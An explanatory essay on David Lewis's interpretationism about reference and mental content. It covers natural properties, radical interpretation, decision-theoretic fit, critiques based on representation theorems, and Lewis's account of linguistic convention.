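# Interpretationism about reference and mental content, and the role of natural properties

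## What is interpretationism, and what are natural properties?

Interpretationism is a view in the philosophy of language and mind about what makes the word "London" refer to London, and what makes a state of someone's brain a belief about rain. It holds that words have their referents and thoughts have their contents because the best interpretation of the relevant facts about the speaker or thinker assigns them. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) worked out the most developed version. He came to think that it needed a metaphysical distinction between natural properties, such as being green, and the countless arbitrary properties that no language has a word for.

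The question belongs to metasemantics. Semantics describes what expressions mean. For example, "London" refers to London, "is large" applies to large things, and "London is large" is true if London is large. Someone could write down a different but coherent assignment of meanings on which "London" refers to a teaspoon. Metasemantics is the study of why the first assignment is right for English speakers and the second is wrong. Presumably something about the speakers and their surroundings explains this, since the sound of the word "London" has no connection of its own to the city.

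People's decision to call the city "London" doesn't fully explain why the name refers to it, because that decision is already a thought about London, and we would still need to explain what makes the thought about London. Philosophers who take the physical world to be fundamental want an explanation that doesn't presuppose meaning or aboutness. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, expresses this demand with a passage from Hartry Field, according to which there are no semantic facts over and above the facts of physics, chemistry, biology, neurophysiology, and whatever parts of psychology and the social sciences can be stated without semantic concepts.

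Lewis himself started from a weaker assumption. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) assumed that two people exactly alike in every physical respect, including their history, could not differ in what they believe, want or mean. He called this a minimal materialism. It allows that the physical facts might leave some mental matters indeterminate, as long as they are equally indeterminate for both people. It also does not imply that anyone could state the mental facts in the language of physics, though Lewis thought this was possible.

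### Selecting an interpretation, then reading off reference

Interpretationists try to meet the physicalist demand by starting with the whole language, rather than going word by word and tracing a causal chain from each use of "London" back to the city. Williams describes the method as "select and project". Facts about how a community uses its language select an entire semantic theory. For "London" to refer to London in that community is just for the selected theory to entail that it does.

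A French example shows how selection works on Lewis's version. Suppose that French speakers have a convention of uttering "la neige est blanche" only when they believe that snow is white. This convention pairs the sentence with the truth condition that snow is white, and similar conventions pair other sentences with theirs. These pairs are the data. A candidate theory assigns something to each word and gives rules for combining words, which together generate truth conditions for whole sentences. The theory's fit is how well these truth conditions match the data. In the simplest form of interpretationism, the theory with the best fit wins. "Neige" refers to snow because the winning theory assigns snow to it, and the word has no referent prior to that.

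The data here include beliefs, which looks like cheating. Lewis allowed this because he had a separate account of belief, which has the same structure. Suppose that seeing falling drops causes a state in someone's head, and that this state, together with a desire to stay dry, leads them to pick up an umbrella. The data are now the causes and effects of such inner states, and the candidates are whole assignments of beliefs and desires to the person. If the best assignment treats this state as the belief that it is raining, then it is that belief. The account depends heavily on what makes an assignment best, and an interpretationist has to supply standards for this that don't presuppose an understanding of the person.

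For Lewis, people would have the same beliefs even if no one ever tried to interpret them. He imagined a knower who must work out the mind of a man called Karl from all the physical facts about him, but this was a way of dramatising a question about how some facts determine others. It is less clear whether Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, the other two philosophers usually associated with interpretationism, think that beliefs depend on an interpreter. Dennett held that a believer is any system whose behaviour one can reliably predict by treating it as having beliefs and desires (a chess computer was his early example), and that it believes whatever the most predictive interpretation attributes to it. He later described beliefs as patterns that an observer can discern in behaviour. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) contrasts this position with the stronger realist view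 that beliefs are internal states that cause actions. Davidson wrote that a fully informed interpreter could learn all there is to learn about what a speaker means and believes.

Alex Byrne's *Interpretivism* attributes to both men the thesis that, a priori, someone believes something if and only if an ideal interpreter would attribute that belief to them. Because the ideal interpreter has beliefs herself, the thesis cannot explain belief without presupposing it, and for this reason Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretivist. The thesis also leaves open whether belief or interpretation is more basic. Some philosophers go further and hold that interpretation partly constitutes the facts about belief. Bruno Mölder's *Belief* defends this view, while holding that beliefs exist only in an undemanding sense and that the efficient causes of behaviour are non-mental processes in the brain.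 On such views, variation among interpreters carries over to the facts about belief. Devin Sanchez Curry's *Interpretivism and norms* (2020) argues that people apply many different standards when they attribute beliefs, so interpretivists should accept that what a person believes is somewhat indeterminate between interpreters. Lewis's realist version rules out this response, or at least makes it much less attractive, because its standards are meant to pick out what the physical facts determine.

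### Contents as sets of possible worlds

Interpretations assign contents, which Lewis took to be sets of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way for things to be, and the actual world is one such way. The proposition that it is raining in London is the set of all worlds in which it is raining in London. To believe the proposition is to take the actual world to be in that set. Others had thought in terms of truth at worlds before Lewis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)* notes. His distinctive view was that the other worlds are as real and concrete as this one, but a philosopher can use sets of worlds as contents without accepting this view.

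Content of this kind is coarse-grained. A vixen is a female fox, so "there are vixens" and "there are female foxes" are true in exactly the same worlds and therefore express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives this pair as a reason why some philosophers want finer-grained content, since a person could apparently believe one and not the other.

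Fine-grained content has parts. On one common view, the content of "London is large" consists of London itself and the property of being large, so thinking it involves thinking of London. The corresponding set of worlds, those where London is large, isn't divided into a part for the subject and a part for the predicate. Assigning that set to the sentence doesn't settle what the word "London" contributes.

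Lewis refined this account because some beliefs concern who or where one is, and a person could know exactly which world is actual without knowing that. An amnesiac in a library might read a full history of the world, including his own biography, without realising that the biography was his. Lewis therefore took the content of a belief to be, in general, a property that the believer ascribes to himself. The belief that it is raining becomes a special case, in which he ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it is raining. Predicates such as "is large" also stand for properties. An interpretation therefore largely assigns properties to beliefs and predicates, and a good deal depends on how many properties there are.

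### Abundant and natural properties

Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, used "property" for any class of possible things. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including those in other possible worlds. A class whose only members are London, a certain teaspoon and a dragon from another possible world is also a property. Lewis estimated that there are as many possible things as there are sets of real numbers, and thought this more likely too low than too high. If the estimate is right, the number of properties is a larger infinity still, and English or the human brain could specify only a vanishingly small minority of them.

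Abundant properties alone cannot explain resemblance as the sharing of properties. Two peas share infinitely many of them, but so do a pea and a cathedral, and each pair also differs in infinitely many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction* makes the same point about change, noting that if to change is to gain or lose a property, everything is always changing.

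So Lewis singled out a small group of classes as the natural properties. Things that share them resemble one another, and these properties matter to what things can cause. The standard illustration comes from Nelson Goodman. Given some future time *t*, a thing is grue if and only if either it is green and someone observes it before *t*, or it is blue and no one observes it before *t*. (Nothing has to change colour at *t* to be grue.) Every emerald that anyone has observed so far is both green and grue, so people's past use of the word "green" fits either property. Lewis hoped naturalness would break this sort of tie. The grue things are a mixed group, which includes both the green emerald now in a museum case and the blue sapphire that miners will first uncover after *t*.

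The opposite of "natural" in this sense is closer to "arbitrary" than to "artificial". Those who use the term think the difference is objective, so green would have been more natural than grue even if people had had other interests or had never existed. Many philosophers doubt that there is any such difference and think people are projecting their own concerns onto the world. Goodman gave them a good reason for suspicion. Call a thing bleen if it is blue and observed before *t*, or green and not observed before *t*. A speaker who began with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" only by mentioning *t*: a thing is green if it is grue and observed before *t*, or bleen and not observed before *t*. So the fact that grue looks complicated to English speakers does not by itself show that it is less natural than green.

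Lewis replied by pointing to what physicists find out. They discovered, for example, that neutrinos are not all alike. This was the discovery that some natural property divides neutrinos, not just that different neutrinos belong to different classes, which is true of any two things and needs no experiment to establish. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) challenged those who regard all classifications as equal to explain what physicists have achieved in such a case. The challenge is fair, and it seems to show that science cannot treat all classes alike. It is less clear whether it also shows that the preference for some classes would survive a complete change in scientists' aims, and a determined sceptic can object on that ground.

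The perfectly natural properties are at the top of Lewis's scale. A full account of which things have them, and of how they relate those things, would leave nothing out. Lewis thought it was up to physicists to discover which ones exist in the actual world. His examples were mass, charge, and the "colour" and "flavour" of quarks (physicists' labels, unrelated to looks or taste). But he did not define perfectly natural properties as the ones that appear in physics, because there might have been spirits with natural properties that physicists would miss. He left open what underlies the distinction between natural and other properties. Perhaps there are universals, entities wholly present in each thing that has them, as the Australian philosopher David Armstrong believed, or perhaps naturalness or resemblance is simply a basic fact.

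Most words stand for properties that are not perfectly natural, and Lewis relied on what he called chains of definability to rank these. Williams's reconstruction of the idea starts with a language whose only predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, with logical vocabulary such as "and", "not" and "every" added. A formula φ(*x*) in this language defines a property *P* when, necessarily, a thing has *P* if and only if it satisfies φ. *P*'s degree of naturalness is the length of its shortest definition, so a higher number means a less natural property.

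Counting connectives gives a toy measure of length. If being positively charged and having a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0, and the property of having both scores 1. The property of having at least one of them scores 1 if the language has a word for "or", but 4 if it doesn't, since the shortest definition is then "not (not charged and not one kilogram)". The measure therefore depends on choices Lewis never settled, such as which connectives the language has. The choice of predicates, at least, is no longer open in the way it was with green and grue.

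Lewis ranked classes only roughly and computed no scores. He considered the class of silver things more natural than the class of metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things, and he placed all four far above the utterly miscellaneous classes. He thought that long chains of definition lead from physics to cats, pencils and puddles, and that much longer ones lead to the miscellaneous classes.

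Lewis also used natural properties outside the theory of language, to define duplication and laws of nature. On his account, two things are perfect duplicates if they have exactly the same perfectly natural properties, even if they differ in owner or location. The laws of nature are the regularities in whichever true system best combines simplicity with information, provided that its axioms refer only to perfectly natural properties. Without that restriction, anyone could make the most complicated theory simple by inventing a single predicate that applies to things only in worlds where the theory is true.

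## How does Lewis get beliefs and desires from physical facts?

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis gives the knower who has to work out Karl's mind facts about how Karl moves, what light, sound and chemicals his body absorbs and gives off, and what mass and charge each of his particles has, both now and throughout his past. The knower also has causal and counterfactual facts, such as how Karl's arm would have moved if a wasp had landed on it. None of this information is in mental or semantic terms. From it, the knower must work out Karl's beliefs and desires as we would put them in our language, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would put them in his, and the meanings of Karl's sentences and words. Beliefs and desires come in degrees and change over time, so part of the solution might be that at noon on Tuesday Karl is fairly confident of rain.

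Lewis connects the physical facts to the mental ones through a general theory of persons, which he thought everyone already has. It consists of platitudes about how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do. These platitudes partly define their subject, because nothing counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires unless it more or less conforms to them. They also amount to the empirical claim that nearly everyone has a system that conforms. Lewis kept specialist psychology out of the theory because a definition that relied on it would not define the ordinary notions of belief and desire.

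### Charity and rationalisation

Four of Lewis's six constraining principles concern language. The principle of truthfulness is that Karl and the people he talks to normally try to utter a sentence only when its truth condition holds, and expect this of one another. The principle of generativity is that a finite and fairly simple set of rules should yield the truth conditions of all his sentences. The manifestation principle is that the sentences he is disposed to utter should normally express things he believes. The triangle principle is that a belief should have the same strength whether we express it in Karl's language or in ours.

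Lewis preferred to leave these four aside at first and settle Karl's attitudes with the other two principles, charity and rationalisation. At that stage he treated Karl's speech as just another kind of bodily behaviour. Davidson instead started from the sentences that a speaker accepts as true. Lewis suspected that Davidson's version of the problem might have no determinate answer by itself, even if the full problem had one.

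Charity requires us to credit Karl with the beliefs and desires he ought to have. Simply crediting him with our own would be too crude, because his life may have misled him. If every adult in his village told him that whales are fish, and he has never had reason to doubt them, we ought to interpret him as believing it too.

Lewis therefore compared Karl with us indirectly. An inductive method is a way of getting from evidence to beliefs. A single method should lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. Likewise, a single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. The match need only be rough because Karl's upbringing may have taught him to be wary of hasty generalisation or to like raw eel. The standards for what Karl ought to believe are ours,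 but Lewis saw no sense in relying on an opinion we don't hold.

Rationalisation requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea. Lewis spelled this out with decision theory. The expected utility of each thing Karl might do at a given moment is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable Karl thinks they are. What he does should have an expected utility at least as high as any alternative's. Lewis regarded decision theory as a tidy statement of what everybody knows about choice, so he did not think using it broke his ban on specialist science.

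Behaviour here means bodily movement. It is a physical fact that Karl's fingers follow a certain path, but whether he is signing a cheque depends on his intentions. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), Lewis later suggested a way of describing behaviour that falls between bodily movement and intentional action. For example, someone who kicks a ball to a teammate moves in a way that would send a ball within a teammate's reach, if a ball and a teammate were suitably placed. This description doesn't presuppose a mind, since a mindless machine thrashing about in free fall could meet it.

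An interpretation that satisfies charity well may satisfy rationalisation badly, and Lewis expected that the correct one would often be a compromise. If several compromises are equally good, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those compromises differ. But it was a credo for Lewis that two interpretations could not satisfy every constraint perfectly and still credit Karl with different beliefs. If anyone proved that the known constraints allow this, he wrote, they would only have proved that some constraint is missing. This credo protects his approach from counterexamples, but it requires him to admit that the list of principles may be incomplete.

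### States, roles and contents

Lewis came to think that the 1974 paper was too behaviouristic. A reader could take it to imply that having a belief is just behaving in a certain pattern in response to evidence, whereas Lewis thought beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott pieces together Lewis's considered theory from a dozen or so papers and many letters, and argues that critics have mostly attacked a simpler theory.

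For Lewis, a mental state is whatever state plays a certain causal role. *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966) illustrates this with a bicycle lock. A combination lock is unlocked when it is in the state that typically results from setting the combination and typically lets the lock open when someone pulls it. This definition doesn't mention discs or springs, and a mechanic can then find out which arrangement of parts plays the role. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis defined mental states in the same way, by their causes and effects, which include stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. Pain is the state that typically plays the pain role. If neuroscientists find that a certain pattern of neural activity plays that role in human beings, then human pain is that pattern.

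Lewis defined mental states all at once to avoid circularity, since the role of one mental state involves others. A toy theory with two mental terms might say that dehydration causes thirst, that light from water in a glass causes the belief that there is water there, and that thirst and that belief together cause drinking. Replacing the mental terms with variables gives a description with no mental vocabulary: dehydration causes *x*, light from water in a glass causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together cause drinking. Thirst is the first member of the pair of states that fits this description, and the belief is the second.

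Lewis proposed to do this for the whole of folk psychology, his later name for the general theory of persons. People know folk psychology the way they know the grammar of their language. They can tell which explanations of behaviour conform to it but cannot list its principles. If no states fit the full description exactly, the mental terms apply to the states that come closest, as long as these come close enough.

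People can have indefinitely many beliefs and desires, so folk psychology needs a systematic way to pair contents with roles. On Lewis's view, we use contents to keep track of mental states much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. Numbers can do this because the relations between them match the relations between hotter and colder bodies, but the moving molecules in a warm room do not represent the number 20. Similarly, a belief state is probably a pattern of connections in the brain, and the set of possible worlds we pair with it is a label for what the state does. In Elliott's example, one system of beliefs and desires typically causes more coffee-seeking than another. Other things being equal, we label the first system with a higher value for worlds in which its owner has coffee.

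The comparison gives less reason to think that there is a uniquely correct interpretation, since nobody thinks that Celsius is the right scale and Fahrenheit the wrong one. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021) that Davidson took the same view of rival interpretations of a speaker. Lewis needed a way to narrow them down, because he thought that people's beliefs are mostly determinate. On Elliott's reading, folk psychology supplies the equivalent of a fixed zero and unit by limiting what people can reasonably believe and want. For instance, a basic craving for a saucer of mud would make no sense to us. Lewis also counted very unnatural contents as ineligible.

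The labels need not correspond to separate parts of the brain. Lewis compared a person's mental representation to a map of Melbourne on which Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. No scrap of the map carries only that information. So Lewis often took the whole system of beliefs and desires as what has content. Stalnaker (2004), in *Lewis on Intentionality*, agrees that this is possible, but points out that someone with a single map in her head would still have many beliefs, because many propositions must be true for the map to be accurate.

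Ordinary reports of belief do not match the labels either. Suppose Karl sees someone sneaking through the shadows and can't tell that it is Bernard. Other people may truly report that Karl believes Bernard is sneaking about. But the content that explains Karl's behaviour is only that the person in front of him is sneaking about. The report about Bernard is true because he happens to be that person. Lewis's theory is about the content that explains behaviour.

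### Others of Karl's kind

A state's typical causes and effects may differ from the ones it has in Karl. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) criticised his earlier paper for considering Karl in isolation, and compared him to a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what normally produces the state and what it normally leads to. If a factory defect changes the state's causes and effects in one calculator, that calculator still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state. Similarly, Karl may believe himself a fool because he is in the state that plays the role of that belief in most people, even if nothing in his behaviour would lead an interpreter to suspect it.

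The interpreter therefore needs a scheme that pairs physical states with attitudes for everyone of Karl's kind, at all times and in a range of possible circumstances. Karl has the attitudes assigned to him by the scheme that best satisfies the constraints overall, even if that scheme fits him badly. This is how Lewis could allow for a totally paralysed person with a rich mental life, and for a "madman" whose pain has bizarre causes and effects. Such people have to be exceptions, because if the state had those bizarre causes and effects in everyone, it would not play the pain role and so would not be pain.

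Lewis gave no strict rule for choosing the kind. Eric Schwitzgebel's *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) lists four considerations Lewis offered for pain. They favor our own kind, since the word is ours, a kind to which the creature belongs, one in which it is not exceptional, and a natural kind such as a species. For a typical Martian, the Martian kind meets all of these except that it isn't ours. For a human madman, the human kind meets all of them except that he is exceptional in it. In harder cases, Lewis accepted that the choice of kind may be another source of indeterminacy.

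This makes Karl's beliefs depend partly on other people, which is uncomfortable, because whether Karl believes himself a fool seems to depend only on what is going on inside him. Lewis's compromise was that the state Karl is in is intrinsic to him, but its being that particular belief depends partly on what it does in others. Stalnaker doubts that Lewis can then claim to have found a kind of content that depends only on what is inside a person. Lewis wanted to say that if lightning struck a swamp and by chance produced an exact copy of a human being, the copy would share beliefs with us. Stalnaker replies that Lewis could say this only by counting the copy as one of our kind.

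Elliott's undated draft *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more technical problem. In its example, six mice have five neurons each, of types *a* and *b*. The first mouse has five *a*-neurons, the second has four, and so on down to none. Mice with mostly *a*-neurons behave in one way and the others behave in another. The sensible interpretation is that the first three mice are in one mental state and the last three in a different one. But a role has to allow for exceptions. If one exception per state is acceptable, an interpreter could equally well group the first, second and sixth mice together, and the third, fourth and fifth. Each group still behaves typically apart from one member. For any mouse, some such regrouping puts it in the other group, so it is indeterminate which state any of them is in. The same argument applies to human beings, since swapping two people in a very large population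 makes no difference to what is typical.

Elliott is sympathetic to Lewis but thinks the theory needs refining, and he considers two ways to do it. The first is to prefer the scheme with the fewest exceptions, but he believes this creates more problems than it solves. The second is to prefer schemes on which more natural physical states play the roles, though he finds difficulties with this too. Having mostly *a*-neurons, for example, seems more natural than a state that adds the sixth mouse and leaves out the third. If Lewis has to adopt the second refinement, his theory relies on natural properties even before anyone asks which contents the states have.

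### A formal model of fit

In 1983 Lewis gave a simplified model of how contents fit causal roles. An interpretation of Karl consists of two functions on possible worlds. The function *C* gives each world a probability, and represents how Karl is disposed to form beliefs when evidence comes in. The function *V* gives each world a number for how good it is by Karl's lights. When Karl receives evidence *E*, his new degrees of belief are *C*(· | *E*): worlds where *E* is false drop to zero, and the rest keep their relative proportions and again add up to one. If there are finitely many worlds, the value of an action *B* after evidence *E* is

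*V*ₑ(*B*) = Σ *C*(*w* | *E* and *B*) × *V*(*w*),

where the sum runs over all worlds *w*. *C* and *V* rationalise *B* after *E* if no alternative action has a higher value. They fit Karl if every possible stream of evidence *E* would put him into a state that would cause behaviour they rationalise after *E*.

Suppose Karl looks out of the window in the morning, sees either a dark or a clear sky, and then either takes his umbrella or leaves it at home. Let *C* give these probabilities to the weather:

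| | Dark sky | Clear sky |
|---|---|---|
| Rain later | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Karl's choice is no evidence about the weather. Let *V* give 10 to a dry day without the umbrella, 8 to any day with it, and 0 to rain without it. After a dark sky, the probability of rain is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6, so leaving the umbrella is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it is worth 8. After a clear sky, the probability of rain is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, so leaving the umbrella is worth 9 and taking it is worth 8. *C* and *V* therefore fit Karl only if a dark sky would make him take the umbrella and a clear sky would make him leave it.

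Both conditions matter whatever the sky is actually like. Suppose it is clear this morning and Karl leaves the umbrella. If he would have left it under a dark sky too, *C* and *V* do not fit him, although he has done nothing that conflicts with them. This seems right, since a man disposed to run away from clowns may be afraid of them without ever having met one.

Elliott uses the point against a common picture of Lewis's theory, which Hattiangadi had earlier presented as a kind of vote. One voter ranks interpretations by how well the beliefs they assign Karl fit the evidence he has had, another by how well the beliefs and desires they assign him fit what he does, and a third by how natural the contents are. None of these rankings depends on what Karl would have done after different evidence, so the result of the vote cannot either.

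The model takes for granted what Karl's evidence is, and this looks like another fact about his mind that needs explaining. Elliott replies that the interpreter solves for experiences along with everything else. A state that round things typically cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but a much worse one if it doesn't produce the beliefs and actions we'd expect of someone who has seen a round thing.

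Lewis called the simplifications dire. The model leaves out intentions and changes in basic values, and no human brain could store a probability for every possible world. He also did not think people are ideally rational. According to folk psychology as he understood it, people are rational enough to make sense, and an interpreter can go wrong by portraying Karl as too rational.

### The appeal to representation theorems

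Karl's habits with his umbrella fit many combinations of beliefs and desires, because an interpreter who changes his beliefs can often compensate by changing his desires. Given the values above, Karl has reason to take the umbrella if he thinks the probability of rain is over 0.2. If rain without the umbrella scored 4 instead of 0, the probability would have to be over one in three. Perhaps a much larger stock of preferences would settle both his beliefs and his desires, and some theorems in decision theory seem to show that it would.

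According to a representation theorem, if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms (for example, that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water), then there are a probability function and a utility function such that she prefers one thing to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. In some of these theorems, the probability function is also unique. This shows only that her preferences are as if she had those degrees of belief. But if having those degrees of belief is nothing more than having such preferences, then an interpreter who could read her preferences off her physical behaviour could deduce what she believes.

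Hattiangadi and Stefánsson consider this the most compelling argument that the physical facts settle what people believe, and they associate it with Lewis and Davidson. They think it fails because an interpreter who relies on any of the existing theorems faces a trilemma: the theorem leaves the subject's beliefs underdetermined, or it does not apply to ordinary people, or it requires information the interpreter cannot have.

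The theorem that Lewis and Davidson had in mind, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, leaves beliefs and desires underdetermined. In Jeffrey's theory, people have preferences among propositions, and these preferences fix only the product of a proposition's probability and its utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of a woman called Karla, who would like each of two propositions to be true. One is that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career. The other is the same, but with Copenhagen instead of London. Even if Karla's preferences satisfy all the axioms, they may not settle which proposition she thinks is more likely.

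Some numbers help to show why. Set the utility scale so that a tautology has utility 0. Suppose that the London proposition has probability 0.30 and utility 2, and the Copenhagen proposition has probability 0.32 and utility 1. Now choose a small number *c* and change every probability *p* and utility *u* as follows:

*p*′ = *p* × (1 + *cu*) and *u*′ = *u* / (1 + *cu*).

The products stay the same, and so does the order of the utilities, as long as 1 + *cu* is positive for every world. So the new numbers represent the same preferences. But with *c* = 0.1, the London proposition has probability 0.36 and the Copenhagen proposition 0.352, so Karla now counts as thinking London more likely.

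Hattiangadi and Stefánsson state the result for any two logically independent propositions whose products of probability and utility are not close to zero. This is slightly too general, because if the two propositions had the same utility, the change would multiply both probabilities by the same factor and so would not change their order. The problem this result raises would disappear if there were no limit to how good or bad things could be for Karla, since 1 + *cu* would then be negative somewhere for any *c* other than 0. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's preferences are unbounded in this way, and it would be odd if having beliefs required them to be.

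The statistician Leonard Savage obtained a unique probability function by assuming more about preferences. In his theory, an act is any function from states of the world to consequences, and people have preferences among all such acts. These include constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that even a weakened version of this assumption is too strong for actual people. It would require them to have preferences about an act that has the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity lasts another 200,000 years. No one could perform such an act, and no sensible person thinks she could, so if having beliefs required preferences about it, nobody would have beliefs.

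Other decision theorists make the probabilities unique by adding to Jeffrey's theory, but the interpreter lacks the information these additions require. James Joyce adds facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident in, but the interpreter was trying to find out facts of this sort. Richard Bradley adds preferences among conditionals. Someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. An interpreter can offer her chicken with white wine or beef with beer and see which she takes, but it's hard to see what choice would reveal her preference between the conditionals.

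### How much of the objection survives

Elliott replies that Lewis's theory never depended on a representation theorem. The axioms of such a theorem are usually much stronger than the decision theory it concerns. For example, Jeffrey's theorem requires preferences over infinitely many propositions, but someone can conform to his decision theory as long as some coherent combination of beliefs and desires would produce her preferences. Folk psychology does not include the claim that Karl satisfies the stronger axioms, or that his preferences alone fix his beliefs. Lewis always relied on evidence and standards of reasonableness as well.

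Elliott also objects to reading preferences off choices. Suppose Karl is cycling along a two-lane path and another cyclist is coming towards him in his lane. Karl prefers changing lanes to continuing and letting the other cyclist go round him, and he prefers continuing to stopping. On the usual view, this second preference means that he would continue if continuing and stopping were his only options. But to face that choice, he would have to learn that he couldn't change lanes, and he might then suspect that the other cyclist couldn't either, in which case he would stop. An interpreter could infer Karl's preferences from his choice only by also considering what he had learned, and Lewis's model already accounts for that.

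Elliott seems to be right about Lewis, and his reply deals with much of the trilemma. If folk psychology requires only modest rationality, the theory can apply to ordinary people. If the interpreter solves for evidence, beliefs and desires together, she doesn't need to know any of them in advance. (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson had argued that charity comes too late to help, because an interpreter who applies it must already know how Karla takes her evidence and what she believed before she got it.)

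Underdetermination is harder to dismiss, because the altered numbers for Karla also pass the test of fit in Lewis's simplified model. If an action has value *v* after she gets some evidence, its altered value is *v* / (1 + *cv*), which is higher whenever *v* is higher. The two interpretations therefore rank her actions in the same order whatever she learns, and what she would do given different evidence doesn't favor either one.

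The remaining constraints are the principles of charity or humanity. When *c* is positive, the altered Karla is more optimistic than the original, and the best outcomes matter less to her. If her evidence plainly favours snow in Copenhagen, an interpretation on which she thinks snow in London more likely makes her less reasonable, so charity counts against it. Charity could probably exclude large values of *c* this way. Very small values would be harder to exclude, and would leave a little indeterminacy about how confident she is. Lewis could accept that, since he doubted that real people have exact degrees of belief. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson could not accept it if there is a fact about which city Karla thinks more likely to have snow and the constraints fail to settle it. They add that appealing to naturalness would not help, because the rival probability functions need not differ in how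 natural they are. Principles about reasonable belief and desire would therefore have to rule out the rival interpretations, and Elliott acknowledges that Lewis said very little about what those principles are.

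## How do conventions give sentences their meanings?

According to Lewis, once an interpreter has worked out what Karl and his neighbours believe and want, she can work out what their sentences mean by finding their conventions. Language seems obviously conventional, since English speakers could have used "big" to mean small, but the American philosopher W. V. Quine had argued that calling it conventional explains nothing. He reasoned that conventions are agreements, and nobody remembers agreeing to the rules of English. The first language couldn't have come from an agreement, because people would have needed a language to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that we can hardly imagine a parliament of speechless elders agreeing to call a cow a cow.

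In *Convention* (1969), Lewis replied that people can have conventions that they never agreed on and may be unable to describe.

### Conventions without agreements

Lewis started from what he called coordination problems, which he took from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on game theory. In one example, two people are talking on the phone and the line goes dead. They both want to resume the call, which will happen only if one of them calls back while the other waits. Neither minds who does which. If resuming the call is worth 1 to each of them and failing to is worth 0, their situation looks like this:

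| | Ben calls back | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann calls back** | 0 | 1 |
| **Ann waits** | 1 | 0 |

The two outcomes worth 1 are equilibria, which means that neither person could have done better by acting differently if the other's action had stayed the same. Because there are two equilibria, what Ann should do depends on what she expects Ben to do, and likewise for Ben. But if the original caller has always called back, they can both expect this to happen again and act accordingly, even if they have never discussed it. David Hume made a similar point about two people rowing a boat, who keep time with each other without exchanging promises.

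Lewis revised his definition of convention in "Languages and Language", a paper in Gunderson's collection *Language, mind, and knowledge* (1975). On the revised definition, a regularity *R* is a convention in a population if and only if, with few exceptions:

1. Everyone conforms to *R*.
2. Everyone believes that the others conform to *R*.
3. This belief gives everyone a good reason to conform to *R* too.
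4. Everyone prefers that all conform to *R* rather than all but a few.
5. There is an alternative to *R* that people would have had the same sort of reason to conform to, and the same preference for, if the others had conformed to it instead.
6. Conditions 1 to 5 are common knowledge. Everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Driving on the right meets these conditions in the United States, but breathing doesn't, since nobody breathes because other people do. The fourth condition excludes cases like a concert where everyone stands because the people in front are standing. Each person has a reason to stand but would be glad if a few others sat down.

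*Convention for One Thought* (2026), which extends the idea to coordination between a person's past and future selves, describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view. But philosophers have challenged several of the conditions. Tyler Burge objected that an isolated community might believe its language is the only possible one. Its members would not know that the fifth condition holds, but their language would presumably be as conventional as any other.

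### Truthfulness and trust

Lewis used "language" as a technical term for a function that pairs sentences with truth conditions. One such function pairs "it's raining" with the condition that it is raining where the speaker is. A second pairs it with the condition that it is snowing there, and a third leaves it out. All of these functions exist whether or not anyone speaks them, just as numbers exist whether or not anyone counts with them. So we need to explain why a particular population uses one of them, *L*, rather than the others.

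Lewis answers that the population has a convention of truthfulness and trust in *L*. People are truthful in *L* if they try to utter its sentences only when *L* makes those sentences true. They are trusting in *L* if they expect the same truthfulness from everyone else, and so tend to believe what they hear.

Suppose Ben sees rain through the window as Ann is about to go out without an umbrella. He wants her to know about the rain and expects her to take "it's raining" as a sign of it, so he has a reason to utter that sentence rather than "it's snowing". Ann believes that people around here generally utter "it's raining" only when it is raining, so she has a reason to believe that it's raining now, and she goes back for the umbrella. Everyone benefits from this practice and would rather that nobody departed from it. A language in which the two sentences swapped truth conditions would have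 served them just as well if everyone had used it. If all this is common knowledge, they have a convention of truthfulness and trust in a language that pairs "it's raining" with rain, which is why, in their community, the sentence means that it's raining. Ben could still lie to Ann, but his lie would work only because most people conform to the convention.

Lewis's 1969 book required truthfulness but not trust, as Schwarz notes in *Language Use Without Trust*. Adding trust makes the coordination between speakers and hearers explicit, because each side's conformity gives the other a reason to conform. In *Trust and Dyadic Conventions*, Schwarz explains why he had long thought this condition either redundant or wrong. If Ann expects Ben to be truthful and thinks he can see the weather, she will believe him without a further convention of trust. If she thinks he is guessing, it's hard to see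 why a convention should require her to believe him. The objection seems right about Ann, but it leaves most of Lewis's account intact, since he could require only truthfulness and still say which language a population uses.

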